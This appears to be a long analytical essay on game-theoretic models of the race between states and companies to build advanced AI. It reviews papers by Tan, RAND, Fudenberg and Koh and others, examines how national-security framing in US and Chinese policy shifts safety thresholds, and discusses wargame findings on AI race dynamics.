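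Suppose two teams know each other's abilities and one is 0.2 ahead. The laggard can win by setting its safety slightly more than 0.2 below the leader's, but the lower safety makes winning worth less. So the leader chooses the highest level of safety that doesn't tempt the laggard to overtake, which is the lead divided by the enmity. If enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity is 1, these become 0.2 and 80%. At an enmity of 0.2 or less, the leader takes every precaution.

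Armstrong and his co-authors also found that adding teams, or giving teams better information about who is ahead, can make a disaster more likely. A leader who knows that a competitor is right behind has a reason to cut back on safety. A government that shared intelligence about a rival's progress with its own developers could therefore make them less careful.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), modeled a race in which players who wait learn more about a risky technology. In the rule, learning would raise p for an actor that waits. Suppose advancing now is 70% safe, another year of work would make it 95% safe, and R is 50. Without the learning, waiting is better if the rival's chance of moving first is below about 35%. With the learning, that threshold rises to about 40%. The effect is small because D is ten times V in this example, and most of the value of waiting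 comes from avoiding the catastrophe.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) studied how states invest in safety when they don't know how capable their rivals are. Information is a recurring difficulty in this literature, because a state may rush if it learns that a rival is close and hold back if it learns that the rival has stopped.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in the RAND paper *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, objected that Armstrong and his co-authors left out what motivates the players to invest in AI. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, partly fill that gap with a model in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Above a certain market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Splitting the same resources among more firms shifts the balance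 towards speed and raises the risk. In some of the model's environments, consolidation or the entry of a cautious public developer can improve welfare. So a state-backed laboratory could make a race safer if it is more cautious than the firms it competes with.

### How the size of the catastrophe can drop out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, works through a race in which somebody is certain to deploy. (The first version dates from December 2025 and the current one from May 2026.) Two states compete to be first with AGI. The leader pays K, collects most of a prize V if its system is safe, and suffers the catastrophe if it isn't. The follower pays nothing and gets a fraction f of the prize if the leader's system is safe, but it suffers the same catastrophe if not. In the notation used here, their payoffs are:

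Leader: (1 − f)pV − (1 − p)D − K

Follower: fpV − (1 − p)D

A state prefers to lead when the leader's payoff is the higher one. Because the term (1 − p)D is the same in both lines, subtracting one from the other removes it, and what remains is

V > K / ((1 − 2f)p)

Tan calls this the "cancellation effect". The value at which deploying is better than nothing happening at all is a different number, found by setting the leader's payoff above zero:

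V > (K + (1 − p)D) / ((1 − f)p)

With K = 10, f = 0, p = 0.5 and D = 100, a state will race to deploy once the prize is worth more than 20, although deploying has a positive expected value only above 120. If the prize is worth 60, the leader expects 30 − 50 − 10 = −30 and the follower expects −50. Each state would rather lead than follow, so they race and take an expected loss that both would have avoided by not deploying. Tan calls the range between 20 and 120 the "suicide region". If D doubles to 200, the lower threshold stays at 20 and the upper one rises to 220, so the region becomes twice as wide.

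Tan makes two slips in this part of the paper. He writes the width of the region as the lower threshold minus the upper one, which is negative and falls as D grows, but he claims that the width rises. Reversing the subtraction fixes this. The condition he states for the region to exist also doesn't follow from his thresholds. With f = 0, the region exists whenever D is above zero and p is below 1. Neither slip damages the main argument.

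Tan contrasts the race with nuclear deterrence, in which a state that does not strike first survives. Waiting is worth zero there instead of −(1 − p)D, so the catastrophe still affects the comparison, and the same numbers give a threshold of 120. The catastrophe cancels out in the race because of the assumption that the danger will arrive whether or not a particular state holds back.

The danger grows if a state believes that its own precautions are better than its rival's. The advantage of leading then also includes what Tan calls the "saviour premium", which is D multiplied by the difference between the two chances of a safe outcome. If D is 100 and a state puts its own chance at 0.5 and its rival's at 0.45, the premium is 5 and the threshold falls from 20 to 10. If D is 200, the threshold falls to zero. A state with this belief therefore deploys sooner the more it fears a catastrophe.

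Both sides can believe this about themselves, though at most one can be right. The premium can also be negative. A state that put its rival's chance at 0.6 would have a premium of −10 and a threshold of 40. Convincing evidence that a rival is careful could therefore slow the race, so governments have some reason to show each other their safety work.

Tan also predicts that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable accident, would change little, because it would only raise estimates of D. This conclusion seems premature, because an accident would probably also lower estimates of p, and a fall from 0.5 to 0.25 would double the threshold from 20 to 40. It might also convince each government that the other had become frightened.

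### Liability and prize-sharing

Since the shared loss cancels out, Tan proposes a loss that would fall on the deploying side alone. A developer would put money into escrow or a catastrophe bond before deployment and forfeit it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. With D = 100, a liability of 50 raises the race threshold from 20 to 70. A liability of 200 raises it to 220, the point at which deployment becomes worthwhile for the two states taken together. The right amount is 2D because each state would suffer D.

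No developer could deposit twice the cost of global ruin. Tan accepts this and suggests the rule for severe accidents that people would survive, where even a partial deposit would help. Under his formula, a developer pays the liability only when the system fails, whereas under his escrow it would lose the money for any uncertified deployment. A penalty of that kind works like a larger K. His players are sovereign states, so no higher authority could collect the money. A government could impose the rule on its own companies, but that would slow only one side unless the rival did the same.

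Tan's other remedy is to share the prize. If the follower is guaranteed about 45% of it, the race threshold in the example also rises to 220, and with an equal split neither side has a reason to hurry. He builds on the "windfall clause" of O'Keefe and colleagues (2020), which would redistribute the profits from very advanced AI. In the decision rule, sharing reduces R as well as V, and with q = 0.5, cutting R from 50 to 10 raised the threshold from 0.59 to 0.77.

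If AGI gives the winner a decisive advantage, as Tan assumes, the follower cannot punish it for keeping the whole prize. Prize-sharing therefore looks more practical where advantages are smaller. Verification also has a weakness in Tan's account. Monitoring lets the leader take its time if it shows that a rival is far behind, but it may set off a sprint if it shows that the rival is close to success.

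### Choosing before the race starts

In the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, two countries simultaneously choose whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate. The first to reach AGI gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the slower country has a chance x, below one half, of being first. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c because of the added risk.

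With invented values of A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.2, a country can expect:

| | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to baseline | 60 | 36 − c |
| Accelerate | 84 − c | 60 − c |

In the right-hand column, c appears in both cells and cancels, just as the catastrophe does for Tan. If the rival accelerates, a country gains 24 by doing the same, however large c is. In the left-hand column, c appears only once, so its size matters. If c is 10, accelerating gives 74 against 60, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 40, it gives 44 against 60, and mutual restraint becomes stable. The general condition for a prisoner's dilemma is

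(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Above that value of c, the authors call it a coordination game. It is the trust dilemma under another name.

In a repeated version of the model, the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. The temptation to accelerate is then weighted by the chance that AGI arrives in the current round. In the example with c = 10, the temptation is 24 − 10 = 14. If the chance of AGI is 10% per round, restraint holds as long as it earns a country at least about 1.6 more per round before AGI arrives than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn 14 more. An agreement is therefore easier to keep while AGI seems far off. A good time to build the habits and inspections it needs would be well before either side thinks AGI is close. But acceleration may bring in more money before AGI arrives, in which case repetition makes restraint harder.

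Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask a similar question about a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans in virtually every economically relevant field. Each of two states either races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its system fully safe. A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe costs C to everyone. Losing safely is worth 1 minus the winner's advantage. When the states are equally capable, their formulas give these minimum values of C:

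| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty about the technology | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (1) | Low (0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all (1) | Higher (0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Partial (0.7) | Low (0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good ("preemption"). Both pause if it is more than 8.9 times as bad ("safe harmony"). Between those thresholds, either a mutual pause or a mutual race can last ("trust"). With the V of 10 and D of 100 used above, a catastrophe is ten times as bad, just enough for both to pause.

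The fourth world, "subversion", arises when one side is more able than the other. If the front-runner would win 88% of the time when both sides pause, and a catastrophe is twice as bad as a win is good, the front-runner pauses whatever the laggard does. But the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing, which is worth the risk. A state that heavily funds a second-place developer could push a contest in this direction, even while the leader is trying to be careful.

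The 15% figure is a judgement based on surveys, none of which yields that number directly. In one survey of over 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. If the risk from racing were 5%, the 1.6 in the first row would rise to 2.9. A "pause" in the model is closer to a very careful race than to a ban, because somebody still wins in the end, but safely.

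The paper argues that a stable moratorium is becoming more likely because concern about losing control has grown, citing open letters, polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit and the new AI safety institutes. These show that people worry, but a government can easily set up an institute and still refuse to give up a lead. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Its reading of recent politics deserves more caution than its formulas, which readers can check for themselves.

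### Pacing, and whether a rival can see it

Countries can adjust their speed during a race, and *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this with two firms that can change speed at any moment. Each firm's capability can grow at any speed up to 1, while safety research advances at a steady speed g. There is no danger while the more capable system stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits becomes more likely the further capability runs ahead. Fudenberg and Koh wrote the model for profit-maximising firms but think it might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

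A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. A firm that races instead of keeping pace with safety research moves faster by 1 − g. If both race, each gains (1 − g)(α − β) in profit growth. If one slows down while the other races on, it gives up (1 − g)α. The outcome depends on how the danger of racing, expressed as a hazard rate, compares with these two numbers:

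| Hazard rate | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research moves faster, at g = 0.9, they drop to 0.1 and 0.2. A hazard of 0.3 would therefore lead to a race in the slower case and pacing in the faster one, because a developer gives up very little by keeping step with fast safety research. This gives governments a direct reason to fund safety research, because it changes what rivals will do as well as how safe their systems are. Pacing still fails if safety research has already fallen too far behind, since the leader then prefers to keep going.

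The model includes no special concern for relative gains, but it is easy to add. If a government puts a weight k on the capability gap, both α and β increase by k. The lower cutoff depends on the difference between α and β, so it stays at 0.5. With k = 1, the upper cutoff rises from 1 to 1.5. Pacing remains possible at the same hazards as before, but the two sides could end up racing instead over a wider range of hazards.

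Pacing requires each side to notice when the other speeds up. Developers often keep their newest models internal for a while. If a model becomes visible only after a delay, a side that cheats can race throughout the delay and keep the lead it builds. With the same α, β and g, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard, pacing survives a delay about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, follow internal work. Such access is awkward for a government-backed developer if the state wants to hide its progress, because the same secrecy would hide its restraint.

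Trust matters even when stopping is permanent. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026) models two firms that can stop but never restart. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, both stop by the point where a further step would add more risk than profit. If they find out slowly, racing until disaster can become self-enforcing. The paper then lets each firm suspect that its rival is a "crazy type" that never stops. With little trust that the rival is rational, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, stopping immediately and racing forever are both possible. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Finding out faster can do harm at moderate trust, because each firm then loses little by waiting for the other to stop first.

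### Why the models disagree

| Model | Can the rival hold back? | How bad is losing safely? | Can each side see the other's choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | No, it chooses only its safety | At worst, as bad as disaster | No, though abilities may be public |
| Tan | No | No prize, but better than catastrophe | Not relevant, since someone deploys anyway |
| Abraham and colleagues | Yes | The loser still gains something | Not when the countries choose only once |
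| Roussel and colleagues | Yes | Never worse than getting nothing | No |
| Fudenberg and Koh (pacing) | Yes, at any moment | Lower profits | Yes, at once or after a delay |

Most of the disagreement between Tan and RAND comes from the first question, as Tan himself says. He argues that RAND describes countries deciding whether to start a race, while he describes one already under way, in which acceleration is the default. That may be a fair description of a few weeks before a deployment. But the size of the catastrophe cancels out only if the rival is nearly certain to race. With R = 10, q = 0.9 and D = 100, the threshold in the decision rule is 0.34. If D rises to 1,000, the threshold rises to 0.84. So even a 10% chance that the rival would hold back makes the size of the catastrophe matter a great deal.

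The rival is making the same calculation. If officials in Washington race because they are sure Beijing will, and officials in Beijing race because they are sure Washington will, each belief is true only because of the other. Treating q as fixed leaves out the possibility of changing it.

Another, less visible assumption is that whoever moves first ends the contest. The catastrophe term in Tan's model cancels because only one system ever gets the chance to fail. Suppose instead that the rival is certain to advance, that advancing doesn't stop it, that each side has an even chance of being first, and that either system can independently cause the catastrophe. If each system is 90% safe, joining the race raises the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 19%. With V = 10, D = 100 and s = 1, the safety threshold for joining is then 0.90 for R = 10 and 0.63 for R = 50, compared with zero under the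 rule with pre-emption. The extra danger would be smaller if the two systems used the same methods and would fail together. Still, the argument that "they will build it anyway" is much weaker if a second unsafe system adds to the danger.

Tan describes the follower as losing its sovereignty, but his equations give it a payoff of zero, which is far better than ruin. If losing were as bad as ruin (R = 100), the threshold at q = 0.5 would be 0.45, compared with 0.77 when R = 10.

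### The case for a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, and that people who call it a prisoner's dilemma have misread their own premises. They reason that if superintelligence is powerful enough to make racing worthwhile, it is also powerful enough to make a loss of control disastrous, and a rival who saw superintelligence coming might go to war to prevent it.

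*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, shows that a small risk of catastrophe can be enough for that conclusion. When the rival is certain to hold back, the risk at which racing stops being worthwhile is the same as for an actor with no rival. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk is enough to turn the game into a trust dilemma, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough. The essay also points out that this threshold doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose the race, because an actor can't lose to a rival that holds back.

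Fudenberg and Koh recount an exchange at the January 2026 World Economic Forum, where Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" to the question of whether he would support a pause that all his competitors were certain to join. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. A player in a prisoner's dilemma would answer no, although neither man's answer was binding and neither speaks for a government.

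The essay's point about losing is correct but can mislead, because a worse loss still raises the amount of trust the game requires, as a greater concern for relative gains did. Suppose V = 10, D = 100 and p = 0.8, which makes the contest a trust dilemma. If R is 10, a state should hold back when it is at least 57% sure that its rival will. If R is 50, it has to be 80% sure, and if R is 100, 88% sure. Few governments are that sure of what their main rival will do. In practice, a trust dilemma with a very large R may look just like a prisoner's dilemma, although inspections can help only in the trust dilemma.

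A reader of the essay raised a different objection, that winning might be as good as doom would be bad, for instance to someone who expected AI to cure ageing. The risk would then have to reach 50% before mutual restraint was stable. A few individuals could see it that way, but it is a strange position for a government, because most of its citizens would get the same cures from a safe system a few years later.

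Roussel and colleagues report that another critic, James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, wrote that a ban on superintelligence would "hand an enormous advantage to China" and cited Alibaba's announcement of over $53 billion in investment. This is a good argument against the United States stopping alone, but nobody in this debate needs to defend that proposal. The argument has little bearing on an agreement that binds both countries, except as evidence that Chinese companies are also moving fast and that q is high without an agreement.

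The most damaging objection is to Abraham and colleagues' assumption that both countries assess the risks and benefits in the same way. All the thresholds depend on p, and the two countries may estimate it differently. If officials in Washington think a system is 95% likely to be safe and officials in Beijing think 70%, with V and D as above, Beijing faces a trust dilemma but Washington faces a prisoner's dilemma. Because 95% is above 0.91, Washington would advance even if it were certain that Beijing would not. Promises and inspections of Chinese laboratories would not change Washington's choice. Only a lower estimate of p, a smaller V or a larger counted loss would change it, and Beijing, knowing this, would have no reason to hold back either.

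## How national-security framing changes the estimates

Officials and developers have to estimate how likely a rival is to advance and how large the loss would be if it got there first. Their estimates depend partly on how other people describe the situation. National-security framing describes the United States as being in a contest over AI on which its safety depends. This framing has spread in Washington since 2017, when China's government announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. The framing may well be accurate, but either way it can change several of the estimates in the decision rule, usually in ways that lower the threshold for proceeding.

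### Calling a matter a threat to survival

Securitization theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in a 1998 book, explains why describing something as a security issue matters. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) summarises the theory's main claim as the idea that security is a status people confer on a matter, and not simply a fact about it. Someone presents the matter as a threat to survival, and if the audience agrees, extraordinary measures become acceptable. A town that would fight a new power station for years may accept one in months if it believes that a war depends on it. The threat can also be real, as when a country facing invasion does things it would normally refuse to do.

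In the decision rule, national-security framing can lead people to accept pressing ahead with a low chance of a safe outcome, which they would normally refuse. But securitization can also slow a developer down. Guo and Zhang treat warnings about existential risk from AI as attempts at securitization too, and a public that saw uncontrolled AI as the threat to its survival might accept compulsory tests, or a halt, that it would reject as ordinary regulation. The effect therefore depends heavily on whether leaders name the rival or the technology as the danger.

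### How close the rival is, and how bad second place would be

The word "race" implies that a rival is close behind, so it raises q, the believed chance that the rival advances if we wait. Some of the people who raised q had a financial interest in doing so. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, citing the *New Yorker*, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI had Pentagon contracts, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more on AI than the United States. Private funding suggests a different picture, at least for two prominent developers. The Chinese company Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while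 Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

The framing also raises R by making second place seem more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote that superintelligence would give a decisive economic and military advantage and that the free world's survival was at stake. This is the same belief in decisive advantage, and *Against racing to AGI*, like Fearon, doubts that the winner could completely dominate the loser.

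We can see how much each belief matters by using the version of the rule in which the rival's system could also cause the catastrophe, with V = 10, D = 100, K = 0 and s = 1.

| What the decision-maker believes | q | R | Threshold p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival is some way off, and losing to it would be a setback | 0.3 | 10 | 0.84 |
| The rival is some way off, but losing to it would be a grave defeat | 0.3 | 50 | 0.74 |
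| The rival is close, and losing to it would be a setback | 0.8 | 10 | 0.53 |
| The rival is close, and losing to it would be a grave defeat | 0.8 | 50 | 0.29 |

Believing that the rival is close lowers the threshold more than believing that defeat would be terrible. Even if R rose to 100 while q stayed at 0.3, the threshold would be 0.64, still above the 0.53 that comes from a close rival and a mild loss. As before, the catastrophe counts for less the more certain the rival is to advance. Politicians argue mostly about how terrible a Chinese victory would be, but the claim that China is about to win needs more scrutiny.

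Governments can make that check. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race* (2025), tells the intelligence agencies to prioritise collecting and distributing intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects. Good intelligence could lower q as easily as raise it, and it eventually lowered q in the case of the "missile gap" that Americans feared around 1960.

### Secrecy and the people who object

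National-security framing can also make a system look safer than it is, by excluding some of the people who would have found its faults. President Trump's November 2025 order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), created a federal programme to use AI for scientific discovery. It requires the Energy Department to follow classification rules and apply the highest standards of vetting to anyone seeking access. It also requires a yearly report on six topics, from computing capacity to partnerships with companies, none of which is the safety of the AI systems. Chinese authorities have also told the country's AI leaders to avoid travel to the United States over security concerns, according to a Reuters headline cited in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025).

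Secrecy can help safety by making models harder to steal, since a stolen model helps a rival catch up. A laboratory that guards its models well may lower q, and so raise the threshold, but lose some of the outside criticism that would have corrected its estimate of p. Which effect is larger depends on whether the secrecy covers only the model or also the results of its safety tests.

Even when nothing is classified, objectors can lose influence if their audience comes to see them as helping the other side. Transformer reports that when Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI regulation at a Capitol Hill panel with two Chinese scientists, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Doug Kelly, who runs the Meta-funded advocacy group American Edge Project, said that a coordinated Chinese propaganda campaign was trying to persuade Americans to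 stop building data centres, and that lawmakers calling for more regulation were falling for it.

Suppose five reviewers put the chance of a safe outcome at 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.50. The average is 0.76, below the 0.84 threshold in the first row of the table, so the developer should wait. If officials dismiss the two most worried reviewers as naive about China, the average rises to 0.90 and the developer goes ahead. Its managers could apply the rule correctly and sincerely believe they had taken every precaution.

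Suspicion of campaigns to stop AI development can be reasonable, since a rival state would like its competitor to stop and might well pay for such a campaign. That is a good reason to look into who funds a pressure group, but not to ignore a technical objection, which anyone with access to the system can check regardless of who made it.

### One threat picture for everybody

The unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic of several developers decides for all of them, is worst when their errors are independent. Getting their view of China from one source might therefore seem safer.

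Suppose each of five developers has a 20% chance of overestimating the threat badly enough to press ahead with a system that is only 90% safe. If they judge separately, the chance that at least one presses ahead is 67%. If they share one assessment, the chance is 20%, but all five then press ahead together. If the systems fail independently and no developer's success stops the others, the overall chance of a catastrophe is about 10% when the developers judge separately and about 8% when they share an assessment.

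That result assumes that the shared assessment is as reliable as each developer's own. If the shared assessment is wrong half the time, because the people who supply it benefit from alarm, the chance of a catastrophe rises to about 20%. The developers also lose a way to discover the error. Pooling evidence is a good remedy for the curse, but it doesn't help when all five developers have the same estimate.

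The American assessment seems to have come from a fairly small circle. Transformer cites a *WIRED* report that several of the people behind the 2022 chip export controls had overlapped at one think tank, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and at the White House science office. Because of this shared background, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, though it doesn't make them wrong.

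### Race language in Washington and Beijing

The White House opened its Action Plan by stating that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and compared this race with the space race. The introduction refers only to "global competitors" and doesn't name China, but Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, summarised the policy as about supremacy in the race with China, and the plan has a section on countering Chinese influence in international bodies. The practical consequence is mostly deregulation, which lowers K in the decision rule. The plan orders agencies to find and repeal rules that hinder AI, and to review the Federal Trade Commission's past investigations for legal theories that burden it.

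A government that calls AI vital to national security also has a reason to want systems that work. The same document has sections on research into the control and robustness of AI systems, on testing them, and on evaluating the national security risks of the most advanced models, and it includes a promise to monitor for unforeseen risks. These sections could raise p if agencies fund them well.

The Genesis Mission order also describes a race for "global technology dominance" but names no rival country. It compares the effort to the Manhattan Project, an odd model for a race because Germany was never close to a bomb. The comparison may reflect the scale of effort Trump wanted more than a view about who was behind in the race.

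American officials have disagreed about what the race is for. President Biden's advisers worried about who would reach AGI first. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser in Trump's White House, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, said winning meant that the world would run on American technology, according to Transformer. Losing market share implies a much smaller R than losing independence does. But both camps say "race", so a listener could easily combine one camp's fear with the other's confidence about safety.

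Chinese official documents on the civilian economy describe AI quite differently. Transformer reports that the AI Plus plan, the most comprehensive statement of China's AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The plan aims to spread AI through industry to help a slowing economy and an ageing population. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, mentions general AI only to say that China will "explore" its development paths. In *People's Daily*, the state planning commission compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Everyone can have electricity, so the comparison suggests a large V and a small R.

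China's statements on governance suggest the same. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China in 2025, describe a 2024 resolution by the Communist Party leadership that proposed an "AI security oversight system", and a governance plan that Premier Li Qiang announced in 2025 with a call for "global solidarity". But a government risks little by making such statements, and a country that is behind has good reason to praise cooperation.

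Chinese texts show that Beijing has some interest in its position relative to other countries. The 2017 plan, for example, set a goal of leading the world by 2030. Anthropic's paper on competition between the United States and China, *2028* (2026), points to Chinese military strategists who see AI as a means to catch up with the American armed forces and eventually surpass them. The civilian plans treat AI mainly as a tool for growth, while some of the military writing treats it as a contest.

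China also has a strong security frame, but much of it concerns domestic matters. Guo and Zhang measured which words appear close together in official policy texts from 2023 to 2025, using a score that reaches 1 for words that always occur together. In the American texts, the words closest to "safety" were "robustness" (0.38) and "reliability" (0.34). In the Chinese texts, the word closest to *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was "stability" (0.24). They conclude that China's AI governance is largely about social order and what systems generate. If so, a Chinese developer can face heavy controls and a higher K without much protection against a loss of control over the system. The American half of the comparison is probably out of date, because the texts include a Biden order that Trump has since revoked.

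| Document | How it describes the contest | Rival | What it mainly changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The White House, AI Action Plan | A race for global dominance | "Global competitors"; China in some sections | K down, q and R up |
| Federal Register, Genesis Mission order | A race for technology dominance | None named | K down, V up, less outside checking |
| China's AI Plus plan | Spreading AI through the economy | No race to AGI | V up |
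| Anthropic, paper on 2028 | A continuing contest for advantage | The Chinese Communist Party | R up, and q down if the policies work |

### How companies use the frame

American companies adopted the national-security frame early and have used it often. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead, according to Transformer. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the congressional hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses frequently appealed to what the investor Ian Hogarth had called "AI nationalism". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Google as saying that policy decisions will determine the outcome of a "global AI competition". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Action Plan, by Transformer's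 count, and cited beating China as a reason both to build data centres faster and to loosen copyright rules on training data.

A company that wants looser copyright rules would want them with or without China, so these documents are poor evidence about q, though better evidence of which arguments companies expect to persuade officials. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington, attaching the word China to anything gets it done.

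Anthropic's paper makes a more careful case. The company objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, and instead describes an ongoing contest over who will set the rules for AI. It says that American models are at least several months ahead, and wants the United States to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. To do this, it wants the country to enforce chip controls and stop Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones. One of its main reasons is safety, since it argues that if the two countries are nearly even, companies will release models without proper precautions and governments will be afraid to regulate them.

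In terms of the rule, Anthropic wants to lower q so that American developers can adopt a higher threshold. The reasoning is sound, and it matches Armstrong and his co-authors' finding that a leader with a bigger lead takes more precautions, but a lead only makes caution possible. Anthropic recommends three groups of policies, covering chips, access to models and exports of American AI, and none of them would require an American developer to use any of its lead for safety. Anthropic would also gain commercially from measures that hold back its Chinese competitors.

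In Anthropic's preferred future, China has to wait until 2029 or 2030 for abilities that American laboratories have in 2028, and the American advantage deters Chinese aggression. A Chinese official who read this would have good reason to raise his own estimate of R. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts and thinks they go best when the United States has a large lead. Such a lead may give the United States more bargaining power, but it is hard to see why China would open its laboratories to a rival that had just said it wanted to stay two years ahead.

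### Experiments on relative gains

Grieco's coefficient k is the weight that a state puts on the gap between its own payoff and its rival's. A higher k raises both V and R. Several experiments suggest that how people see a situation changes this weight, so national-security framing could also lower the threshold through k.

In *Motivations for Choice*, Rousseau (2002) tested the realists' assumption that people are obsessed with relative gains. He found that the weight people gave to relative gains varied with their beliefs, the opponent and the context, and that they often followed other rules instead, such as aiming for an equal split. This fits Powell's view that a state's concern about relative gains depends on the threat it faces.

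The two studies in *Regulatory Focus and Interdependent Economic Decision-Making* come closest to testing national-security framing. People concerned with security, meaning the avoidance of loss, cared more about relative outcomes, while people concerned with growth cared more about absolute ones, whether they were generous or selfish to begin with. If officials respond the same way, presenting AI as a security matter would raise k, and presenting it as a source of growth, as the AI Plus plan does, would lower it. In the earlier worked example, raising k from 0 to 1 lowered the threshold from 0.83 to 0.64.

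*Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War* reports a survey experiment run during the US-China trade war. When a trade policy benefited both sides, people wanted their own country to gain more. When the other side was losing, this concern no longer drove their opinions, so the study found no general wish to hurt the rival. This is mildly encouraging for AI agreements because it suggests that rivalry affects how people want to share gains more than it makes them enjoy the other side's losses.

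All three studies examine individuals' choices about money, trade or simplified international disputes. A minister deciding whether to delay an AI system has advisers, more information and a career at stake. None of the experiments included a catastrophe for both sides among the payoffs.

### Simulated races

People have faced that kind of payoff in the game *Intelligence Rising*. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. Usually, four teams play as two states and two technology companies. Each turn, they secretly choose policies and divide up their research effort, and a facilitator determines the outcome. If a team deploys the most advanced kind of AI, a dice roll helps decide whether it is safe, with odds that depend on the safety research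 done beforehand.

In almost all the games, the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team the choice to delay because of safety concerns, but no team took it. Many players knew the dangers well. In at least ten games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance, and five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry a lot about AI.

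Gruetzemacher and colleagues also found that companies in the games usually stressed safety when they talked to governments but neglected it in their own research. The teams tended to split into an American and a Chinese bloc. In quite a few games, the bloc that was behind attacked the one ahead to stop it from deploying. Agreements to slow down were rare, and at least one team usually cheated on them. Players representing the Chinese government were at least as careful about safety as those representing the United States.

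The games show how people who care about safety can still deploy an unsafe system, but they can't show how much of that comes from the national-security framing. Every game was a race with conditions for winning, and none was run without a rival for comparison. Players who know they are on the last turn also lose nothing real by gambling, whereas a government would have to live with the result. The findings rest on the recollections of three facilitators who designed the game, with written records for only 17 of the 43 games. A more useful experiment would give two sets of players identical payoffs and describe the other side as an enemy to only one set.

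The facilitators changed their minds about something that bears on R. They became more willing to accept China getting there first, provided that an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states, and came to see such guarantees as critical to a good outcome. A guarantee would make second place less frightening if the loser could trust it, but the facilitators admit that it is unclear what would stop the winner from breaking its word.

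### Whether the frame is accurate

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, warned that race rhetoric could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and raise the risk of conflict, though they accepted that it reflected real changes, including China's announced ambitions. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since become more critical and now calls the story of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". He and Loke wrote in The Wire China that China does not appear to be racing towards AGI. Most influential policy advisers there think that present methods will probably fall short of AGI, the top leaders have not made it a national priority, and there is no sign of a huge state project to build it.

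Transformer adds the more telling point that the Chinese government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a serious state-led attempt would need. A text quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* goes further, saying that the real race to AGI is among mostly American companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) also finds no obvious public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence.

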